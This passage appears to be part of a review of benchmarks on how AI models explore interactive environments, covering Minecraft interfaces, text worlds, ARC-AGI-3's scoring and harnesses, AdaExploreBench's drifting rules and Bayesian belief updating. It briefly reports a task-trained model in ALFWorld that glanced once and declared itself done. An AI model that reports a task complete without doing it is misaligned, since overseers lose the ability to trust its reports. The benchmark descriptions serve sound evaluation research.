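The same model can therefore look very bad or nearly perfect at Minecraft, depending on the interface. The macro tools helped much less on the player-made maps because the tools' routines were written for the normal game.

Xie and colleagues also changed what the model saw and how it acted, separately and together, pausing the game while the model was thinking. Replacing only the screenshots with text left Claude's score on the stages almost unchanged, at 38.6. Replacing only the keyboard and mouse with commands lowered it by 5.8 points. Replacing both raised it to 81.0. Testing only one of these changes might have suggested that the interface wasn't the problem. Each score comes from a single run per stage, so small differences mean little, but the increase to 81.0 is large.

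GPT-6 Astra scored low with screenshots because it gave up early, which is also a failure in an interactive test, but a different one from searching badly. It ended all 16 of its stage runs with most of the time left and reported that it had not reached the goal. In a separate ten-hour task that covered the whole game, it stopped after half an hour and scored 7.9 when it had basic tools and the game kept running while it thought. When the game paused for it to think, it used the full ten hours and scored 43.4. Xie and colleagues conclude that it progresses about as far as the other models when it keeps playing.

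Human reviewers in *MineExplorer* attributed most of the milestones that Claude Opus 4.6 missed to navigation failures. This label also doesn't show why the model failed, because a model may fail to reach a target by looking in the wrong places or by seeing it and steering badly.

### Remembering a famous game

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, so a model that makes an iron pickaxe may be following a recipe from its training data. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), even Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, named the right ingredients for 66% of all items and 81% of the items needed for tools.

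Recalling facts about a game saves time, but it makes a high score weak evidence of how the model would do in a world that nobody has written about. A model also may not use what it knows about the game. Guides to Minecraft explain that ten crystals heal the Ender Dragon, but the Gemini agents had been trying to kill it for more than seven hours before one of them pointed this out to the others.

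One remedy is to remove tasks that depend on knowledge of the game. Ju and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 3,382 small tasks and kept the 1,497 that seemed to need only general knowledge. This reduces the advantage of having read about Minecraft, but the remaining tasks still take place in a world familiar to the models.

A stronger remedy is to change the rules. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a text version of the game and changed which materials an item requires and whether the player has to mine, craft or smelt to get it. The agent had to work out the requirements of 67 items by trial and error, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded.

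The agent's planner was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, which started with its own assumptions about the rules. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of handling failed attempts. In the first, a program counted successes and failures and ruled out actions that kept failing. If every action failed, it treated the list of materials as wrong and tried materials that had worked for similar items. In the second, the model received its past attempts and had to correct its own mistakes. In the third, nothing corrected the mistakes.

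They tested the correction of actions and of materials separately, with the program always handling the other. The table gives the share of items whose required materials the agent had learned correctly by the end:

| What corrected the mistakes | Actions, normal rules | Actions, changed rules | Materials, normal rules | Materials, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
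| The model | 93% | 12% | 57% | 30% |
| Nothing | 84% | 12% | 53% | 13% |

Under the normal rules, the model seemed almost as good as the program at correcting its actions. Once the actions had changed, its corrections were no better than making none. It did somewhat better with changed materials. Its success under the normal rules had therefore depended heavily on what it already believed, much like the success of models with helpful labels in the bandit experiments. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a leading model of late 2026 might adapt much more easily.

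Other tests use the same idea. *Mars* (2024) changes the terrain, animals and crafting rules of Crafter, a simpler game modelled on Minecraft, so that cows may attack the player instead of serving as food, for example. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents experiment to discover how parts of Minecraft work, then use their findings to build devices from redstone, the game's version of electrical wiring. Some tests go further and use games built from scratch to be unfamiliar.

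### Exploring a text world without a task

Text worlds require no vision and reduce control to short commands such as "open drawer 1", which makes it easier to measure exploration on its own. *Look Before You Leap* does this in three text worlds: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (Minecraft-style crafting). Each model had up to 100 steps to explore and was given no task.

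To score this, a program uses the game's internal data to list the places, the important objects and the actions that work on them. A model's *coverage* is the share of this list that it discovers. For example, it gets credit for a room by entering it and for a drawer by opening it. The same untrained copy of Qwen3-4B then received each model's findings and attempted tasks in that world.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success |
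|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task reward | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task reward | 12.6% | −1.2 points |

Training on task reward raised Qwen3-4B's task success rate from 23.4% to 73.9% but cut its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. A test that measured only task success would have missed this drop in coverage. The drop occurred mainly in ScienceWorld and TextCraft, while coverage in ALFWorld fell only from 35.5% to 32.8%.

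In one ALFWorld bedroom, a task-trained model looked around once and reported that it was done. A model trained on both tasks and exploration spent 49 steps there and learned that it could carry only one object at a time and had to open a drawer to see inside.

Stopping at once is reasonable for a model that has been rewarded only for completing tasks, so low coverage doesn't prove that it would explore badly when given a task. But the failed task attempts also suggest that it would. In these attempts, models trained only on tasks repeated themselves in 63% of their actions, compared with 25% for models trained on both tasks and exploration. In one kitchen, a model trained only on tasks tried to cool a mug with the fridge while standing somewhere else, and it was still repeating the command when it ran out of steps.

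The combined training used one exploration attempt for every five task attempts. It raised Qwen3-4B's task success rate to 77.2%, or 79.5% if the model could explore first. Exploring first didn't help the model trained only on tasks, whose rate went from 73.9% to 73.5%.

### Quizzes and text adventures

A model can also complete a task without learning much about its surroundings. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task2Quiz. A model carries out tasks in a text world of 3 to 20 rooms, then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock and whether a given box is locked.

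GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of what a model knows about its environment.

The scoring may exaggerate this difference. If the apple was in the kitchen and a model never went there, "Where is the apple?" counts as unanswerable, and the model should recognise this. A model that explores less gets more of these questions, which may be easier than answerable ones. Qwen3-32B's higher score is therefore not clear evidence that it knew more about the world than GPT-5.1.

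The rule makes the quiz a test of whether models recognise what they don't know. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 63% of the questions about location but only 36% about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to a lack of exploration, because a player has to try the box to find out. But a model that hadn't tried it could still have answered correctly by recognising that it couldn't know. The low score therefore suggests that GPT-5.1 often misremembered what it had found or guessed about things it hadn't checked.

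Longer games put more strain on memory. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 commercial text adventures, which can take people more than 30 hours each. A model has 500 steps per game and keeps the full history, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Its score depends on how many of the necessary objectives it reaches.

As the history grew, the models of mid-2025 often walked in circles or acted as if they had picked up objects they had never touched. In the game *Wishbringer*, most struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed. They only had to reverse their earlier directions, which were still in the history, so more exploration would not have helped.

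Walkthroughs of these old games are easy to find online, so models may be recalling solutions here as well. Each model plays every game twice, once with the official hints and once without. If a model does much better with the hints, it probably had trouble working out what to do. If it fails even with them, it more likely had trouble carrying out the solution or keeping track of where it was.

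## Games whose rules are hidden or change

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of tests, made new games for ARC-AGI-3 so that models couldn't rely on remembered walkthroughs. Players have to work out the goal, the rules and the controls.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 games: 25 public demonstrations, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that tuning a system on the public set gives it little advantage.

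The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a square or undoes the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they don't rely on colour conventions such as green for "go". They draw only on ideas that the designers consider basic to human thinking. For example, objects persist and can collide, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

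Each game has several levels. The first is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out success by luck, the designers had programs play at random and aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can be easier, and random play solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, who had no instructions either. Ten people played each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

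### Scoring by number of actions

Only actions in the game count towards the score, not reasoning or tool calls. For each level, the testers take the people who finished it and use their median number of actions as the baseline, *h*. If a model finishes the level in *a* actions, its score for that level is

S = (*h*/*a*)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. (The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) An unfinished level scores 0.

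If the baseline is 20 actions, a model scores (20/25)² = 0.64 for taking 25 actions and (20/40)² = 0.25 for taking 40. Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would score 0.5.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total. A game might go like this:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
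|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 5.17 out of 15, so the model scores 34.5% for this game. Even with perfect efficiency on the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average over all games.

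To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level. By then the model could earn at most 4% on that level, and the paper calls the effect on scores negligible. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 never attempts levels 3 to 5, even if it was close to understanding the game.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is hard for people to reach too. The average is probably this low because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, while a tester's own score counts each failure as zero.

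Trying a key to see what it does counts as much as a move towards the goal, so learning quickly improves the score. But the score doesn't separate exploration from execution, so a model that explores wastefully can get the same score as one that learns the game quickly but takes a roundabout route. The models also aren't told how ARC Prize scores them, so they may use extra actions to check a theory even though this lowers their score.

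### How the early models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of these two models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote a strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

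Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, and in other games the models tried moves that would have made sense in Tetris, Frogger or Pong. This resembles the bandit experiments with misleading labels, except that here the models supplied the labels.

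A model could finish a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be solved despite the mistake, but the second required matching and pushing shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models had similarly low scores but different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, which requires mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

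GPT-5.5's apparent indecision may have been partly due to the standard test software, which discarded each model's private reasoning after every move. A model that has to interpret the game afresh each turn will keep reconsidering earlier questions.

### From below 1% to 100%

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the usual harness, now called the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter.

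Later models show the same kind of gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores in the foundation's results of 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. The table there doesn't name the harness, but its scores for the other three models match their Provider Adapter scores. The ranking of the newest models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the Provider Adapter, where both score close to the maximum.

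With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model either failed to understand a game or, once it understood the mechanics, used roughly as many actions as a person would. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

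Astra's notes partly show how it kept track. It wrote down objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. For example, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the next changes to make to two coloured mechanisms.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the action counts and other secondary figures deserve less weight than the two main scores.

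### What each harness keeps between moves

With the Standard harness, the model receives a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should win. Its whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can include notes for later turns. But current models do much of their reasoning privately before they reply, and that reasoning doesn't carry over.

OpenAI noticed the problem in July, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 squares, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames before this happened. People need about 50 actions to finish one level of a game called vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level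 before a model finished it.

The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning, in a form that the testers can't read. When a conversation gets too long, the model's provider compacts it, replacing older material with a summary instead of deleting it. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. (Its official 7.8% was for the harder semi-private games.)

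ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but mattered a lot with the Standard harness, probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to redo it. Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

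The model had also improved, although Constantin credits the harness rather than the model in the headline. With the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even with its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones.

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness on its official leaderboard, because people can build their own understanding of the games into one. In an example from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize took this as evidence that a harness designed around known games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones.

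Preserving a model's reasoning is different because it gives the model no hints about the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted this after OpenAI published its results. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to all API users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He added that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

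ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models through the same minimal interface and leaves each model to decide what to write down. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its provider designed for it.

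The Provider Adapter score is more informative about exploration than the Standard score. A model that has lost the results of its earlier experiments can't build on them, even if it chose the experiments well. A low Standard score may therefore reflect poor notes rather than poor exploration. Similarly, GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors on a grid map once a program listed the squares it had visited.

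Other harnesses have helped models turn what they observe into explicit rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against past observations, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. The comparison with its score of 13.3% favors the harness, because Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result.

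A weaker open model can also do well if it keeps good records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran offline on a single graphics card. Its agents tested theories with short batches of actions and saved confirmed rules and rejected theories in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, so the files explain only part of the score.

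### Learning across trials

*Can Foundation Models Actively Gather Information in Interactive Environments to Test Hypotheses?* (2025) had already separated models' ability to gather facts from their ability to build on them, in experiments with two text games called Feature World and Alchemy.

In Feature World, objects differ in features such as colour and shape, and a fixed hidden rule determines which features bring a reward. The model has to find the rule by choosing objects to test. Models chose tests that narrowed down the possibilities almost as quickly as the best strategy would.

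In Alchemy, the player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. Hidden rules determine what each potion does to each stone. The player gets new stones and potions on every trial, but the rules stay the same, so a player who learns them early should do better on later trials.

Models didn't improve from trial to trial on their own, but they did when the prompt told them to summarise their observations at regular intervals. They could then also relearn the rules after an unexpected change. As with the periodic summaries in search tasks, the model had already seen everything in the summary. Without the prompt, it collected useful facts but didn't turn them into knowledge it could apply later. ARC-AGI-3 also requires models to apply what they have learned, since its later levels build on the earlier ones. Opus 4.7 failed in ka59 because it took the wrong lesson from a success.

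### Rules that change without notice

In a game with *rule drift*, the rules can change during an episode without announcement. Old evidence therefore becomes less reliable with time, and a player may have to recheck facts that would stay settled under fixed rules. Repeating an old test can be the best way to find out whether its result still holds.

Feedback doesn't always reveal a change. Suppose a player has settled on arm B of a bandit because it gives a reward of 0.9 and arm A gives 0.6. The player will notice at once if B's reward drops to 0.1. But if A's reward rises to 1.0, B's rewards stay the same, and the player can learn about the improvement only by trying A again.

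*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such changes. In each episode, the model chooses among four actions of increasing strength, in settings such as healthcare or cybersecurity. For example, it might ignore a computer, watch it, restrict it or disconnect it, based on figures such as the number of failed log-ins and the volume of outgoing data. Only some of the figures matter, and a hidden rule determines how strong the response should be.

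The rule belongs to one of four families, which the prompt explains:

- **Additive:** the relevant figures count towards a weighted total, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.
- **Conjunctive:** every relevant figure has to pass its threshold.
- **Disjunctive:** a single figure passing its threshold is enough.
- **Lexicographic:** the figures have an order of priority, and the first one to pass its threshold decides.

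The model isn't told which family applies, which figures matter or whether the rule will change. Before each batch of cases, it can make up test cases, called *probes*, and see how good each of the four actions would be. It decides how many to make, if any. It then chooses an action for each case in the batch and learns how well it did. At some point in the episode, one of the relevant figures stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

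A sensible player would start with an ordinary case and change one figure at a time to see which ones affect the answer. After working out the rule, the player could repeat a few old probes before each new batch. A different answer would prove that the rule had changed, but these probes would miss a change that affected only other cases.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 episodes. The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions nearly as good as the best one. Random choice scores 0 on average, and choosing the best action every time scores 100. Change recognition measures how accurately a model identified what had changed.

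| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per episode | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

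The models that hardly probed did badly, so some exploration seems necessary. But among the top three, the models that probed less scored higher, with Gemini probing least and DeepSeek most.

The six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy on the first batch after the rule changed. They recovered only partly, and on the last two batches each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

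Models often failed to revise their account of the rule after it changed. Wang and colleagues asked the models which figures mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end of the episode. The model gave the same answer both times in 36% of the episodes that could be compared. GPT-6 Luna did so in 66% of its episodes.

The models were better at detecting that a new figure had become relevant than that a familiar one had changed direction. In 17.7% of episodes, a model identified both the figure that had dropped out and its replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%. To detect a reversal, a model must first learn the original direction correctly and then discard it when it is no longer true.

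In episodes where a model rechecked more of its earlier probes, it tended to identify the change more accurately, with a correlation of 0.37 across all models' episodes. The correlation was strongest for Qwen3.8-27B (0.66) and GPT-6 Sol (0.59). Rechecking didn't necessarily cause the success, since a model that has already detected something wrong may also be more likely to recheck.

### Evidence, drift and forced probing

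Wang and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time to find out what was holding the models back.

Normally, the program removes each completed batch from the model's history. The model keeps the results of its own probes and a record of how well it did, but no longer sees the cases or its choices. When Wang and colleagues left the batches in the history, average accuracy rose by 9.4 points, and four models gained more than 15 points. The models could therefore make good use of evidence they hadn't gathered themselves.

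However, Qwen3.8-27B got worse, and it cut back its own probing more than any other model did. The free evidence included cases from before the rule change, which can mislead a model that has stopped checking.

Keeping the rule fixed raised average accuracy by 6.2 points. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol hardly changed. The weakest models gained less than 1 point because they hadn't learned the original rule.

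Requiring a minimum number of probes before each batch raised the average number of different probes from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is choosing informative probes, though they note that they didn't measure probe quality directly.

This conclusion may not hold for the best models. Wang and colleagues describe the 33.9 as an average across all models, but the eight figures in the main results average 48.8. The six models other than Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol average exactly 33.9, so the forced-probing experiment seems to have left out the two strongest. More probing may well help only models that choose their probes well.

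The models' answers also suggest that they settled for incomplete rules. When Gemini 3.8 Flash named a figure as relevant, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 67% of the relevant figures. A model that misses a relevant figure is also likely to miss a change involving that figure.

### Why models solved one test and not the other

Leading models had almost solved ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026, while no model reached 70% on AdaExploreBench, which appeared in October. The obvious explanation is that the rules in AdaExploreBench drift. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals of its own games as deterministic and closed-ended, so a rule that a player has worked out stays true.

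But drift can't be the whole explanation, because removing it raised average accuracy by only 6.2 points. GPT-6 Sol stayed near 62% even when the rule never changed.

The choice of models probably matters more. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model, which are the ones that did so well on ARC-AGI-3. Two of their models have separate scores in ARC Prize's table, and neither came close to solving its games:

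| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | AdaExploreBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.3% | 52.9% |

ARC Prize's table doesn't give a separate score for GPT-6 Sol, which shares a row with Astra and Luna. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 less than four weeks later. If GPT-6 Sol was nearly as good, a model can do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still have difficulty with AdaExploreBench.

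The harness could also account for part of the difference. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score depended on keeping its reasoning and a summary of its earlier play. AdaExploreBench deletes some of what the model has seen to force it to gather its own evidence, but this also makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to changing rules. Restoring the deleted material raised accuracy by more than removing the drift did.

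The tests also differ in what happens when a model has worked out only part of a rule. In ARC-AGI-3, a model with a faulty theory usually gets stuck on a level and has to keep experimenting until it finds a better one or runs out of actions. In AdaExploreBench, a model can stop probing at any time, submit its choices and move on to the next batch with partial credit. Nothing blocks its progress, so it has to detect on its own that its rule is incomplete. That may be why so many models stopped at rules that were mostly right.

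The kind of rule also affects how hard it is to discover. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, pressing a key once may show that it rotates an object. In AdaExploreBench, the model has to estimate weights and thresholds from numbers, some of them irrelevant, and a small error in a threshold can lead to the wrong action.

Developers have also had more time and reason to work on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize released the first preview games in July 2025 and offered $2 million across its 2026 competitions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that training data covered the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being given it. ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder to cover in training data, but companies could still train models on large numbers of similar games.

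Finally, the percentages mean different things. A model gets 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by matching the median successful person on every level, even if a perfect player would need far fewer actions. To get 100% on AdaExploreBench, it would have to choose the best action every time, including just after a change, so a score of 67% there might be poor or excellent by human standards. A direct comparison would require people to play AdaExploreBench, and models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 to play it with their reasoning preserved, both with and without the drift.

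## How models handle uncertainty across many turns

Many models in AdaExploreBench settled for rules that were only mostly right. A model can do this because it misreads its evidence, chooses uninformative probes, is too sure of its rule or stops too soon, and its overall score doesn't show which. Other experiments test for these failures more or less separately.

### Revising a belief

Bayes' rule determines how much a belief should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose a travel assistant thinks a customer is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about travel time. A price-minded customer picks the cheaper of two flights 80% of the time, and a time-minded one 30% of the time.

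If the customer picks the cheaper flight, the assistant multiplies each type's probability by the chance that a customer of that type would pick it. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for price and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for time. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives probabilities of 73% and 27%.

Later updates are easier to calculate with odds, which are the first probability divided by the second. Each cheaper choice multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, and each more expensive choice multiplies them by 0.2/0.7.

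| Round | Customer's choice | Odds that price matters most | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | Cheaper flight | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | Cheaper flight | 7.11 | 88% |
| 3 | Dearer flight | 2.03 | 67% |

Now suppose the customer says that the first choice was a mistake and that they had wanted the more expensive flight. The assistant has to undo the first update and replace it, which lowers the odds to 0.22 and the probability to 18%. It can do this only if it retains information about how the first choice changed its estimate.

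*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger version of this problem. A simulated customer has preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible customers, all equally likely. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer prefers. After each round, it also makes recommendations for 100 new sets of flights without feedback. Random choice gets 33% of these right.

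| Player | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Program using Bayes' rule | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the program's choices | 57% | 76% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models often stop improving after one round. This is true of the smallest models, but Llama 3 70B improved by 13 points, more than people did. All the models tested are old, and none was trained to reason at length.

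The simulated customers are also unusual because as many of them like expensive flights as cheap ones. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the study, mentions that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. With 500 real people as customers, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because of such assumptions, but still didn't improve from round to round.

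The last two rows of the table show versions of Gemma trained by imitation. One copied an assistant that always recommended the flight the customer would choose. The other copied the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes, and did better. This is probably because the evidence in round 1 isn't enough to identify the right flight, so no model could work out the always-correct assistant's choice by reasoning. The program's choices reflect the evidence available at each stage. Copying the program also raised Gemma's final accuracy on hotels from 37% to 66%, and on products in a simulated online shop from 54% to 73%.

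A model may make a wrong recommendation without having a wrong belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) estimated Gemma's beliefs about the customer from its internal activity, then calculated the best flight for those beliefs. For the model trained on the Bayesian program, the calculated choices matched the program's about as often as the model's own choices did (86% against 84%). For the model trained on correct choices, the calculated choices matched more often than the model's own (78% against 69%), so the model had useful information that it wasn't acting on.

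Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to rate the customer's preferences from 1 to 5. Recommendations that a program computed from these ratings were generally better than the models' direct recommendations.

In the flight task, the customer reveals the same preference whatever the model recommends, so the task isn't strictly interactive. Like single-turn questions with a written history, it tests how a model uses evidence but not how the model gathers it.

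Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how models revise their conclusions in games where they choose their own evidence. They built 474 small games, each with five levels of difficulty. The model sends queries to discover something about a hidden set, sequence, tree or network, then submits an answer. In one variant, the game gives a wrong answer to the second query and corrects it on the next turn. That answer was false from the start, unlike old evidence under rule drift, which was true when the model received it.

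The correction lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 74% to 58% and GPT-5.4's from 49% to 37%. Irrelevant text in the rules and answers lowered their rates by only 4 and 6 points, so distraction probably explains just part of the drop. The false answer may also waste a query, but models rarely ran out of turns in the standard games.

### Choosing an informative question

Uncertainty about which of several candidates is correct can be measured in bits. With 16 equally likely candidates, it is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, because four yes/no questions that each halve the list are enough to find the correct one. The *expected information gain* of a question is the uncertainty before it is asked minus the average uncertainty after it is answered.

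If the answer to a question would be yes for 8 of the 16 candidates, 8 remain either way. Uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 3, so the gain is 1 bit. If the question is about a single candidate ("Is it the otter?"), the answer is yes one time in 16, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise 15 candidates remain, or 3.91 bits. The average uncertainty afterwards is 15/16 × 3.91 = 3.66 bits, so the gain is only 0.34 bits.

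The benefit of the even split depends on how many questions are left. Suppose the player has to name the right candidate after a fixed number of questions:

| Questions before the guess | Chance of success, halving the list | Chance of success, asking about one candidate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 31.25% |

With one question left, the two methods are equally good, even though one yields three times as much information. The extra information helps only if the player can still use it, and the same is true of information gained by trying an unknown arm.

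Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, tested question choice with five tasks, including these three:

- **Word Guess:** the model has up to 40 turns to find a secret word from a list of 40, with feedback on the letters after each guess.
- **Circuit Decoding:** it has 18 queries to work out what several hidden logic circuits do.
- **Movie Recommendation:** it asks a simulated user ten questions of the form "Would you prefer this film over that one?" and then recommends a film from a new list.

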